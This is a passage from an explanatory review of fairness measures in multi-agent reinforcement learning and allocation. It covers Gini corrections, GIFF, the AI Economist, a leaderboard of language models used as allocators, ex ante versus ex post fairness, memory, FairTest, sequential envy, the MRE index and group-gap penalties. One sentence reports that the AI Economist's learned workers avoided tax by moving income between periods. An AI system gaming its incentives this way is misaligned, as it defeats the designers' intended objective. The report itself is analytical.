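Without the correction, even an arbitrator that optimized only α-fairness would leave the job with its first holder, because the α-fair sum rises whenever anyone earns a point and giving up the job earns nobody a point at that step. With a moderate correction, the arbitrator found policies close to the four long turns. When Kumar and Yeoh used the generalized Gini function as the fairness score and set both the fairness weight and the correction high, the arbitrator switched to constant handovers and the total fell towards 50. The Gini coefficient is 0 in both cases, so an auditor would need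 the total to notice the loss.

In a simulation with 1,000 vehicles and real taxi requests from Manhattan, GIFF reduced the variance in the number of trips per driver. Kumar and Yeoh compared it with a variant of an older method by the same group, built specially for ridesharing. As they raised that variant's fairness weight, the variance among drivers first fell and then rose above its level with no fairness adjustment. GIFF didn't have this problem in the tests. Kumar and Yeoh also prove that a higher weight never lowers GIFF's estimate of the fairness gain at a given step. The proof doesn't cover the variance that drivers experience, so an operator who raises the weight still has to measure the result.

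GIFF's most realistic test used records of households in need of housing. The program assigned each household to one of four kinds of help, using predictions of how likely the household was to become homeless again. For each of 38 features, such as race or family size, Kumar and Yeoh grouped the households by that feature and calculated the Gini coefficient of the groups' average risk. GIFF could cut the coefficient by 60% for 90% of the features.

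The Gini coefficient depends on whether it is computed from risks or from the chances of avoiding them. If two groups have a 10% and a 20% risk of losing their housing, the coefficient of their risks is 0.167, but the coefficient of their chances of staying housed, 90% and 80%, is 0.029. The allocator could also bring the coefficient to 0 by letting the first group's risk rise to 20%, which would help nobody. Kumar and Yeoh guard against this by limiting the rise in total risk and reporting how much inequality falls under each limit.

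### Multiplying equality by output

A designer who wants a single score can multiply equality by output. Zheng, Trott and colleagues did this in 2020 in *The AI Economist*, and published a later version in 2022. Four simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins, while another learned policy sets their income tax rates. The tax policy's reward is

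(1 − corrected Gini coefficient) × total coins.

With the correction for team size, a monopoly scores 0. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between tax periods.

The correction also changes what the product rewards. For three agents, multiplying out the formula gives

2 · lowest return + 1 · middle return + 0 · highest return.

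In the week of machine time, this score is 18 for P, 23 for Q and 25 for R. If C earned 40 points under Q instead of 20, with A and B unaffected, the score would still be 23. For four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Training a tax policy on this score therefore doesn't reward it for raising only the richest worker's income, or penalize it for losing that extra income. With the uncorrected Gini coefficient, the richest worker has a small positive weight, so every Pareto improvement raises the score.

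*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product to compare 20 language models as allocators. Each allocator hands out questions, one at a time, to twelve smaller language models of very different ability. Each of the 63 test cases has 50 questions and can run to about 100 rounds, because the allocator reassigns questions that recipients get wrong. Shi and colleagues treat work as the benefit, so they calculate the Gini coefficient from the number of tasks each recipient gets. The score is (1 − Gini) times output, where output is the number of correct answers divided by their cost.

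Equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, is k/12 when k of the twelve recipients share all the tasks equally. GPT-5-High's equality of 0.415 is therefore about the same as if five recipients had shared the work equally and seven had got none.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
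| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Recipients with the best record so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and two simple rules beat all of them. Random assignment doesn't reach an equality of 1 because, with about 100 tasks and twelve recipients, chance alone produces a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.18.

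Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards efficiency at the expense of equality. The models did distribute tasks unequally, but their output was still low. The highest was 69.5, compared with 122.2 for the rule that picks recipients by their record. An allocator could also choose a rule at random for each test case, giving tasks to whoever has the fewest 55% of the time and to those with the best record otherwise. It would average an equality of 0.64 and an output of 76, better on both measures than any of the models. Poor allocation therefore explains the results better than a preference for efficiency does.

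Part of the explanation, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the models that ranked highest for general conversation relied more on recipients' initial ratings than on their actual performance. Memory may also have mattered, because the models saw only the three latest turns, while the simple rules keep running totals.

The models' behaviour also depended on the prompt. Across ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered output by about 6. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation before each choice cut its equality from 0.59 to 0.45. A language model's fairness score therefore describes the model with a particular prompt, and an operator who rewrites the prompt should measure again.

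### What sharing cost

The experiments used different quantities and different measures, so their fairness scores aren't comparable:

| Experiment | Agents or recipients | Measure | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 1 − Gini | apples |
| Xu and colleagues | not listed | Gini | apples |
| Borah | 4 | 1 − Gini | payoffs over the game |
| Jiang and Lu, FEN | 4 on the grid | coefficient of variation, lowest share | use of the resource |
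| Kumar and Yeoh, DECAF | 4 to 10 | variance, lowest return, welfare functions | returns or shares of units |
| Kumar and Yeoh, GIFF | 4 agents, 1,000 vehicles, or groups of households | welfare functions, variance, Gini | returns, trips, risks |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 | 1 − corrected Gini | coins |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | 1 − Gini | number of tasks |

Their efficiency losses are easier to compare. FEN used the resource about 6% less than selfish agents did, and DECAF lost about 4% with one job. Handovers were the only waste in both cases, because a step on the job is worth the same to every agent. The loss was about 42% when a unit was worth five times as much to one agent as to another. In the growth environment, DECAF's split version collected 23% less than its joint version, since spreading resources evenly prevents a few agents from becoming fast collectors. The loss therefore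 depends mostly on how much the agents differ in what they do with the resource, as with the slow and fast agents that share ten hours of machine time. Common resources can be an exception. In the king game, GPT-4o, the model whose king held back, had both high equality and the highest total.

### Nobody measured envy

None of these experiments tested for envy by swapping agents' bundles or roles. GIFF's correction comes closest because it evaluates what would happen if another agent received a resource, but it measures the fairness of the whole group rather than whether the agent would prefer the other's share.

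In Borah's games the omission matters little. All four agents have the same payoff formula, so comparing their payoffs already shows who would prefer whose outcome. It matters more when agents need different things. One of Kumar and Yeoh's environments has five agents who build units from three types of resource, and each agent has its own recipe:

| Agent | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Total collected for 18 units |
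|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 36 of type 1, 18 of type 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 of type 1, 18 of type 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 of type 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 18 of type 1, 54 of type 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 of type 2, 36 of type 3 |

If every agent builds 18 units, close to the average that DECAF achieved, the variance and the Gini coefficient are both 0, and the lowest return equals the average. But agent 3 could build 36 units from the resources that agent 1 collected, so it envies agent 1. No other agent envies anyone. Whether agent 3 has a fair complaint is debatable, because its recipe is the easiest and equal returns require it to collect the least.

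An experimenter could check for envy using existing logs of what each agent collected, without new training. No one has yet done so, so there is no evidence on whether FEN, SOTO or DECAF reduce or create envy. The closest result is from Do and colleagues' recommender experiment, where training for equal satisfaction left 61% of users envious.

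## Average returns, single episodes and fairness over time

Many of the figures in those experiments are averages over episodes, and an average can hide what happens in each one. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with two users. One policy flips a coin and gives everything to the winner, so the returns are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Another policy always gives both users slightly less than half, say 0.49. An evaluator can average the returns and then apply a measure, or apply the measure to each episode and then average the results:

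| Measure | Coin flip | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average return | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Average of the lowest returns | 0 | 0.49 |
| Gini coefficient of the average returns | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the Gini coefficients | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin flip gives every user the same average return, which is slightly higher than the worst-off user gets from the even split. But in each episode it leaves one user with nothing.

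### Why the order matters

In any episode, the lowest return is no higher than any agent's return. The average of the lowest returns is therefore no higher than any agent's average return, including the lowest of these averages. So averaging each agent's returns before taking the minimum can give a higher value than averaging each episode's minimum, but never a lower one.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function's values never exceeds the function's value at the average input. A function is concave if its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. The minimum, the geometric mean of the returns and the generalized Gini welfare function are all concave.

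The Gini coefficient depends on the gaps between agents, and gaps in opposite directions cancel when an evaluator averages returns across episodes before computing it. If the total return is the same in every episode, the coefficient of the average returns can't exceed the average of the per-episode coefficients, but it can if totals vary. For example, if half the episodes give two agents returns of (0, 100) and the other half give (1, 1), the coefficients are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The average returns are (0.5, 50.5), with a coefficient of 0.49, because the episodes with large, unequal returns dominate the average.

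With a fixed total, the two orders of calculation agree when no two agents ever swap ranks. If the scheduler in the week of machine time chose between policies Q and R by coin flip, A would be the worst-off agent and C the best-off either way, so both methods would give a lowest return of 6 and a Gini coefficient of 0.222. If an auditor finds that returns are unequal within episodes but equal on average, the agents are taking turns or their luck evens out. If returns are just as unequal on average, the same agents keep getting less.

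### Ex ante and ex post

Economists call a judgement of fairness ex ante if it rests on expected outcomes and ex post if it rests on what each agent actually received. Researchers disagree about which kind of fairness a learned policy should optimise. Zhang and Shah, like Mandal and Gan, maximise a function of the expected returns. Fan and colleagues maximise the expected value of the welfare function, because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that "this formulation cannot theoretically ensure fairness" and that a policy should maximise the welfare of the expected returns instead.

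The paper's only stated reason for applying the welfare function to average returns is that the function is nonlinear. Another good reason is that scoring each episode separately can hide favouritism. A policy that always gives everything to the first user has a lowest return of 0 in every episode, as does the coin flip. If this policy earned 1.01 instead of 1, the generalized Gini welfare function, applied episode by episode, would rank it above the coin flip. The average returns are (1.01, 0) for this policy and (0.5, 0.5) for the coin flip, which makes the favouritism clear.

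Expected welfare doesn't distinguish a lottery from favouritism, and the welfare of expected returns doesn't distinguish a lottery from an even split. Neither measure alone guarantees fair treatment, but an auditor who has the return vectors can compute both.

The paper's method optimises the criterion that the paper rejects. At each step, the learner's reward is the change in the welfare of the returns so far. Over an episode, these changes add up to the welfare of the final returns, so the learner maximises expected welfare. The paper treats this as equivalent to its stated goal, but by Jensen's inequality the two are not equivalent in general. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the coin flip has an expected welfare of 0.25 and the even split 0.49, so the method would select the even split. Under the stated goal, the coin flip scores higher, with 0.5 against 0.49.

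The right criterion depends mainly on whether the same agents come back. If two agents flip a coin every week for one valuable slot, the expected gap between them is about 8 slots after 100 weeks, or 8% of the total, and about 80 slots after 10,000 weeks, or 0.8%. Over many weeks, expected returns therefore describe fairly well what each agent ends up with, provided that gains in one week make up for losses in another.

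When only one patient can receive an organ, the lowest return is 0 whoever gets it. The ex post minimum, the lowest return in a single episode, therefore gives no reason to prefer a lottery to picking the same kind of patient every time. The ex ante minimum, the lowest expected return, does give a reason, although an average over hypothetical repetitions is of little help to a patient with one chance at a transplant. Where the resource can be split, as machine time usually can, a single decisive allocation should be judged by the ex post minimum.

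Whether the criterion is applied to expected returns or to the returns of each episode also affects how hard the problem is. Fan and colleagues show that maximising the expected geometric mean is at least as hard as allocating indivisible items. They treat each item as a state and each possible recipient as an action, so every deterministic policy is an allocation. No efficient algorithm for this allocation problem can get arbitrarily close to the best result unless P = NP. If the criterion uses expected returns, a lottery can divide any item in expectation, and an efficient algorithm exists.

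### Randomness and memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, some optimal policy picks one fixed action in each state and ignores the past. A fixed action isn't always enough when the goal is to raise the lowest expected return, as the example by Park and colleagues showed. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar case, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, each worth 1 to a different beneficiary. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random with equal odds gives each beneficiary an expected return of 5, and this is the best of the policies that ignore history.

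Policy iteration, a standard training method, never finds it. The method improves a policy by assuming that the old policy will apply from the next step onwards. If the old policy always favours the first beneficiary, the best correction is to favour the second. The next round reverses that correction, and the policy keeps switching between the two beneficiaries forever.

The right odds also depend on how the episode began. If the first beneficiary receives 1 point before the choices start, the best policy favours that beneficiary 44.4% of the time and the other 55.6%, so that both expect 5 points in total. Cousins and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a single action as fair or unfair without knowing the whole policy and the starting state.

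If a third action gives both beneficiaries 2/3, the best policy always takes it and needs no randomness. But neither beneficiary would choose that action for itself, so a learner that let them take turns exploring might barely try it.

When the criterion applies to each episode, a policy may need to remember how much each user has already received. In an example from *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, two users have 10 and 2 points so far, and the policy can give one more point to either. With weights of 3/4 for the worse-off user and 1/4 for the other, welfare is 4.75 if the point goes to the user with 2 and 4.25 if it goes to the user with 10. If the users had 2 and 10 points instead, the policy should make the opposite choice, but the state of the environment would be the same, so a policy that responds only to the state must get one of the two cases wrong.

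Dividing new rewards equally can be less fair than dividing them unequally when past rewards are counted. Siddique and colleagues describe a policy that has earned 10 points for one objective and none for the other, and can now add (5, 5) or (0, 10). The welfare score gives a weight of 0.8 to the smaller value and 0.2 to the larger. On future rewards alone, (5, 5) scores higher, by 5 to 2. With past rewards included, the totals are (15, 5) and (10, 10), and the second option scores higher, by 10 to 7.

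The solution is to add each agent's return so far to the state. The policy's input then shows which agents are behind, and ordinary training methods work again.

Siddique and colleagues also prove that the best policy with memory scores at least as high as any policy without it, and that the best random policy scores at least as high as any deterministic one. These results are not very informative, because policies with memory include those that ignore it, and random policies include deterministic ones. Whether there is a real gain depends on the criterion. Expected returns depend only on how often each action occurs in each state, and a policy without memory can match the frequencies of any policy with memory by choosing actions with the right probabilities. Memory therefore adds nothing for a single allocator judged by expected returns. If the criterion is expected welfare, a single allocator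 with a full record of past returns doesn't need randomness.

Fan and colleagues show how much memory can matter by their criterion. One of n users, chosen at random, first gets 1 point. The policy then chooses one user to leave out, and all the others get 1 point. A policy with memory leaves out the user who already has a point, so everybody ends with 1. A policy without memory does this only by luck, with probability 1/n. With ten users, it leaves somebody with nothing in 90% of episodes. If it is equally likely to leave out each user, every user's expected return is 1 point, so an audit of average returns would not detect this inequality.

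In experiments, taking past returns into account usually helped. Fan and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to serve several routes evenly. Using the same learned estimates, the taxi achieved a higher geometric mean when it considered the returns so far in choosing actions than when it ignored them. In a test by Siddique and colleagues with two endangered species, a version that included past returns in its state did better than one that didn't, and adding randomness improved the result further.

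*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* uses the same idea to correct a finished policy without retraining. A small network scores each action given the returns so far, and the method shifts the policy's action probabilities towards the higher scores. In a simulated harvest with four patches of crops, this raised one policy's average total from 700 to 804, but the reward from the most neglected crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. A policy trained on welfare from the start earned 52 from its most neglected crop and 483 in total, so correction after training did little for the worst-off crop here.

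### Fairness along the way

A policy can treat everyone equally by the end of an episode and still make some agents wait. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two plans for delivering 80,000 doses of a vaccine to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. The table shows doses delivered so far, in thousands:

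| End of month | One country first (A, B) | Gini | Both together (A, B) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 0 | 0.5 | 10, 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40, 0 | 0.5 | 20, 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40, 20 | 0.17 | 30, 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40, 40 | 0 | 40, 40 | 0 |

An evaluator who looks only at the last row can't tell the plans apart, although people in country B may have died while waiting. Alamdari and colleagues define four ways to choose when to look:

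- Long-term fairness depends only on the outcome at the end.
- Periodic fairness depends on the outcome at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness depends on the outcome after every step.
- Bounded fairness depends on the outcome at moments that a rule picks out, such as after every million doses.

The evaluator then has to combine the scores from different months. Averaging the four monthly Gini coefficients gives 0.29 for the plan that serves one country first. Taking the worst month gives 0.5, which applies the max-min idea to months instead of agents.

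Combining scores this way doesn't show who was behind at each moment. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also measure each recipient's lead or deficit against the average and add these figures up over time. In the plan that serves country A first, A's monthly leads are 10, 20, 10 and 0, so its total is 40 and B's is −40. If the shipments went to A, B, B and A instead, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.5 after the first month and 0.17 after the third, but A's lead in month 1 would cancel its deficit in month 3. Whether a later lead should make up for an earlier deficit depends on the resource. For example, a dose in March doesn't undo an infection in January.

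Requiring fairness at more frequent checks can lower the total reward. When GIFF's four agents shared one job in long turns, they ended with equal rewards, but after the first turn one agent had all the reward and the Gini coefficient was 0.75. Constant handovers would have kept the agents within a point of one another throughout, but would have reduced the total by almost half.

### How much to remember

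Adding past returns to the state is hard in practice because running totals keep growing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can replace the full history only if the agents' standing takes finitely many values. They address the problem by making training more efficient. In one test, a shop bakes a doughnut at each step and gives it to one of five customers, who aren't always at the counter. After each real step, the learner also works out what would have followed if the customers' past totals had been different, and trains on those imagined cases too. It achieved higher Nash welfare than the same kind of learner trained without them.

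Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose forgetting instead. Each agent's record is

Z(t) = γₚ · Z(t−1) + u(t),

where u(t) is what the agent received at step t and γₚ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the past fades. At 1 the record is the full total, and at 0 it is only the latest step. For any value below 1, the record can't exceed the largest possible u divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the episode lasts. At γₚ = 0.9 that limit is ten times the largest u, and a past gain loses half its weight in about 7 steps. At 0.99 the limit is a hundred times the largest u, and the half-life is 69 steps.

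Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh give the example of Alice, who is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. Suppose one unit is available per step and the allocator gives it to whoever has the lower record. If past units count in full, Bob gets the next ten. If they are discounted at γₚ = 0.9 per step, he gets the next five, and then the two roughly take turns. Kumar and Yeoh think full compensation could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was away. That seems right if Bob simply came late. If someone had kept him out, forgetting would deny him part of the compensation he was due.

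In the experiment, ten agents compete for two units at each step, and two of the agents always value the units highly. Each learner trained for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Learners with no memory left inequality high at every episode length. Learners that kept full totals did well up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than learners with no memory. Learners with γₚ at 0.99 kept the Gini coefficient low at all lengths, whether they maximised the lowest record or the product of the records. With γₚ at 0.9, only maximising the product worked, probably because the lowest record changes too rarely for a learner with a short memory to learn much from it.

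Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the growing totals. Their proof counts how many cells a grid would need to cover all possible totals. The learners in the experiment were neural networks, which have no grid, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. But large inputs that training rarely covers could plausibly cause the same failure. An auditor of a policy with a fading memory should still use the full totals, because the policy's record can look equal long after the real returns have become unequal.

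### Searching for unfair episodes

Ex post evaluation raises the question of which episodes to examine. Wang and Xie look for the bad ones with their tool, FairTest. It is a genetic algorithm, which means that it keeps a population of episodes, makes variations of them and lets the most promising survive:

1. FairTest runs the trained policy 7,500 times from random starts and keeps 1,500 episodes.
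2. It makes new episodes by mutation and crossover. Mutation returns to a recorded moment, changes the agents' positions and speeds at random, and lets the policy continue from there. Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the whole team is in a similar situation.
3. It scores the episodes and keeps the best candidates for the next generation. A full search has three rounds of three generations.

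Three scores guide the search. The first is Jain's index of the agents' returns in the episode, and the second is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that the episode is fair. The third measures how undecided the policy was between actions, because a small disturbance when it is undecided can change who gets what. An episode counts as a failure only if Jain's index, computed from the rewards the agents actually received, is at or below a threshold.

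Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in three environments. In navigation, the agents must cover three landmarks. In foraging, they collect food that may need several agents to lift. In pursuit, they chase a prey. The threshold was 0.80 for navigation and pursuit and 0.67 for foraging, which is the index when two agents share everything equally and the third gets nothing. In the week of machine time, Q would pass both thresholds with an index of 0.815, although C's return is nearly three times A's.

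The table shows the average number of failures found in ten runs. GMT is a rival tool that generates unusual starting situations. IQL trains each agent separately, and QMIX trains the agents together.

| Environment and training | Random runs | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
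| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

FairTest found between 43% and 412% more failures than the strongest of four competing methods. However, GMT found failures in a wider range of situations in the navigation test with QMIX and both foraging tests.

The size of FairTest's lead is doubtful because FairTest probably ran more episodes than its rivals. Wang and Xie say that every method had a budget of 18,000 episodes, but they report 20,592 unfair episodes for FairTest. Its three pools of 7,500 candidates already total 22,500, and it runs the spliced episodes only after the search has ended.

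Screening candidates before the next generation made the largest difference. In pursuit with IQL, the search found 908 failures without guidance, 1,046 when guided by all three scores and 4,523 once it also screened the candidates. The statistical model was almost perfectly accurate, but its inputs include each agent's total reward, which is enough to calculate Jain's index directly.

The column of random runs may be as useful to an auditor as FairTest's. It suggests that about 26% of foraging episodes are unfair by the chosen threshold, compared with 5% of pursuit episodes and 0.5% of navigation episodes with IQL. FairTest's search shows how unfair an episode can get and in which situations, but its failure count doesn't measure how often users will encounter unfair episodes. FairTest would also flag every episode of the coin-flip policy, so it suits systems in which each episode matters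 by itself.

### Envy when items arrive one by one

Envy also depends on whether agents compare their odds or their outcomes. If a coin flip decides which of two agents gets an item, neither agent envies the other's chances, but the loser envies the winner. With many items, the luck may even out.

Gerdus Benadè and colleagues studied how well this works when items arrive one at a time and the allocator must give each away immediately. Zeng and Psomas (2019) summarise and extend the results in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*. Each agent's value for an item lies between 0 and 1. The allocator sees these values when the item arrives, unlike the food bank that had to learn what its pantries wanted, but it knows nothing about later items. In the worst case, an adversary sets each item's values after seeing all earlier allocations.

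Taking turns can produce a lot of envy when an adversary sets the items' values. If agent A gets every odd-numbered item and agent B every even-numbered one, the adversary can make the odd items worth 1 to B and the even ones worth 0. After 10,000 items, B envies A by 5,000. If the allocator picks each recipient at random, the adversary can't know in advance who will get the next item, and the envy is usually around 100 or less. Envy under random allocation grows no faster than about √T for T items, so the envy per item shrinks towards zero. Benadè and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

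Random allocation doesn't account for the agents' preferences, so it is very inefficient. Zeng and Psomas show that this inefficiency is unavoidable if envy must vanish and an adversary chooses the values, even if it fixes them in advance. With three agents, another allocation would in some cases give every agent nearly three times as much in expectation.

The conflict disappears if each item's values come independently from a fixed distribution that the allocator knows. Zeng and Psomas first treat each type of item as divisible and find an efficient division in which each agent either strictly prefers its own bundle to another agent's or has an identical one. An agent that gets 30% of a type in this division then receives each arriving item of that type with a probability of 30%. If an agent strictly prefers its own bundle, its expected lead grows in proportion to T, while random variation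 grows only as about √T, so after enough items it almost certainly does not envy the other agent. Agents with identical bundles value the items in them alike, up to scale, and the allocator can limit the envy between them to one item. The final allocation is always Pareto efficient.

These results concern envy after the last item. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, measure the largest envy between any two agents after each item and add these figures up over all rounds. The total rises with both the size of a gap and how long it lasts. They assume that the allocator knows all the values in advance, as a housing authority might know when each new building will be ready.

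In their main example, two agents agree on the value of every item. Suppose 100 small items worth 0.99 each arrive first, followed by one item worth 100:

| Allocation | Envy at the end | Cumulative envy |
|---|---|---|
| All small items to one agent, the large one to the other | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| Small items in turn, then the large one to either agent | 100 | 149.5 |

Giving one agent all the small items makes the final allocation almost equal, but the other agent has nothing for 100 rounds. Taking turns keeps the agents even until the last item, which cannot be split and so leaves one agent ahead.

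Goldberg and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee cumulative envy within any constant factor of the minimum, even if all agents have the same values. For two agents with the same values, a simple method comes within a factor of 1.5 if the allocator can choose the order of the items. Requiring envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) after every round instead may be impossible with three or more agents.

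Cumulative envy also depends on how many rounds are counted. In the example, taking turns leaves one agent envious by 100, but the measure includes this envy for only one round because nothing arrives afterwards. If the agents keep using what they received, the envy continues, and after 49 more rounds the two allocations would have the same cumulative envy. Beyond that point, taking turns would produce more.

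## Who loses, group gaps and measurement error

The lowest return, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index are anonymous, meaning they stay the same when agents swap returns, so they can't be used to check whether an operator has kept a promise about a particular agent. If the operator promised A's owner at least 10 points a week, it would break the promise with returns of (7, 9, 20) and keep it with (20, 9, 7), where A's return is listed first, but all three measures are the same in both cases.

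An auditor can print the whole return vector when there are three agents, but needs a summary that still shows which agents did badly when there are a thousand.

### A tolerance band around the mean

*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) constructs four allocations that score almost the same on five standard indices, including the Gini coefficient and Jain's index. In some, most agents are close to the mean and a few are slightly off, while in others a few agents account for nearly all the inequality. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these cases need different corrections, and they propose a measure called the Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE) to tell them apart.

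The measure ignores small differences. An auditor chooses a tolerance τ, and any return within τ times the mean of the mean counts as equal enough. An agent's excess is its distance outside this band:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τ·x̄).

The MRE is half the sum of the gaps between each agent's excess and the average excess ē:

MRE = ½ · (|e₁ − ē| + … + |eₙ − ē|).

In the week of machine time, a tolerance of 25% gives Q and R a band from 9 to 15 points:

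| Policy | Returns | Excess of A, B and C | MRE | Share of the total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |
| Q | 7, 9, 20 | 2, 0, 5 | 2.67 | A 29%, C 71% |
| R | 5, 15, 16 | 4, 0, 1 | 2.33 | A 80%, C 20% |

The MRE is as anonymous as the Gini coefficient, although Nguyen and colleagues call it "identity-aware". If A and C swap returns under Q, the excesses become 5, 0 and 2, but the MRE is still 2.67. The information about identity is in the profile they publish with the index, shown in the last column. The profile doesn't show direction. C has most of the excess under Q because it has too much, and A has most of it under R because it has too little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separate figures for agents above and below the mean.

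A more serious problem with counting deviations above and below the mean together is that the MRE can rise when returns move from a rich agent to a poor one. If four agents have returns of (0, 0, 2, 2), all of them are equally far from the mean, so their excesses are equal and the MRE is 0. Moving half a point from a rich agent to a poor one gives (0, 0.5, 1.5, 2), and the MRE rises to 0.5. This contradicts the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that a Pigou-Dalton transfer can never raise the index. One of their proofs uses a different definition that counts only excess above the mean, but that version also rises, by a third, when the returns go from (0, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 1.5, 2, 2).

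The MRE is also not the smallest transfer that would bring everyone inside the band, although they describe it that way. Under Q, C has to give up 5 points to reach 15, but the MRE is only 2.67. An auditor can find the size of that transfer by adding up the excess above the band and the shortfall below it separately and taking the larger sum, which is 5 for Q, 4 for R and 1.5 for (0, 0, 2, 2).

### Training with a price on inequality

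Nguyen and colleagues also use the MRE in training. The agents maximise their total return, subject to a limit on the average MRE per agent. A multiplier λ sets the penalty on inequality. Every few episodes, the algorithm raises λ if the MRE is above the limit and lowers it if the MRE is below, but never takes λ below zero.

This penalty does depend on identity. Each agent outside the band receives a penalty of λ times its excess, divided by the number of agents outside. Under Q, the penalty would be λ for A, 2.5λ for C and zero for B. A can reduce its penalty by earning more, and C by earning less.

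They added the rule to several existing methods and tested them on the grid where four agents share a single resource. COMA and WQMIX are methods that train the agents together and then let them act separately. The figures are averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Resource in use | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | Coefficient of variation | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% | 0% | 83% | 1.43 | 17.6 |
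| COMA with the rule | 95% | 3% | 61% | 0.99 | 10.5 |
| FEN | 93% | 3% | 62% | 1.04 | 10.9 |
| FEN with the rule | 94% | 5% | 52% | 0.81 | 7.4 |
| WQMIX | 35% | 6% | 11% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with the rule | 78% | 3% | 51% | 0.98 | 9.1 |

The rule cut the MRE by 40% for COMA and 32% for FEN while barely reducing use. The outcomes are still far from the "near-equal" ones that Nguyen and colleagues aim for, since FEN's best-off agent has ten times as much as its worst-off agent. With WQMIX, use more than doubled but the worst-off agent's share halved. Nguyen and colleagues say the rule does nothing while inequality is under the limit. Inequality was probably under the limit for WQMIX, in which case something else changed the result.

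Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven methods on this grid, and the coefficient of variation ranks them in the same order as the MRE.

### Gaps between groups

An auditor often cares less about individual agents than about a kind of agent, such as those with older hardware. The usual measure is the group gap, the difference between two groups' average returns. It can change without the Gini coefficient changing, and the reverse. Suppose two agents are fast and two are slow:

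| Case | Fast agents | Slow agents | Group gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agents ahead | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 4 | 0.125 |
| One of each ahead | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 0 | 0.125 |
| One of each has everything | 16, 0 | 16, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fast agents ahead, all returns halved | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2 | 0.125 |

A designer who trains only to close the group gap could therefore turn the first case into the third, which is much more unequal.

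Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use indices that split exactly into a part between groups and a part within them, such as half the squared coefficient of variation. To get the part between groups, an auditor replaces every return with its group's average and recomputes the index. The rest is the part within groups. In the first case the index is 0.031, all of it between groups, and in the third it is 0.5, all of it within them. The Gini coefficient doesn't split exactly into these two parts when the groups' returns overlap. Speicher and colleagues studied programs that classify people, and found that methods designed to remove the part between groups can increase the part within them so much that total inequality rises.

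### Penalising the group gap

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, train learning agents to reduce a group gap. Their method, Fair-PPO, modifies PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The added penalty is proportional to

α · |gap in average returns over the last episode| + β · |gap in average predicted future returns|.

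The designer chooses α and β, and setting both to zero gives ordinary PPO.

In the main test, some agents like red berries and others like blue ones. They plant and ripen bushes of their favourite colour and get in the way of the other side. Half of the agents on each side can move only every second turn, and these slow agents are the group the penalty is meant to help.

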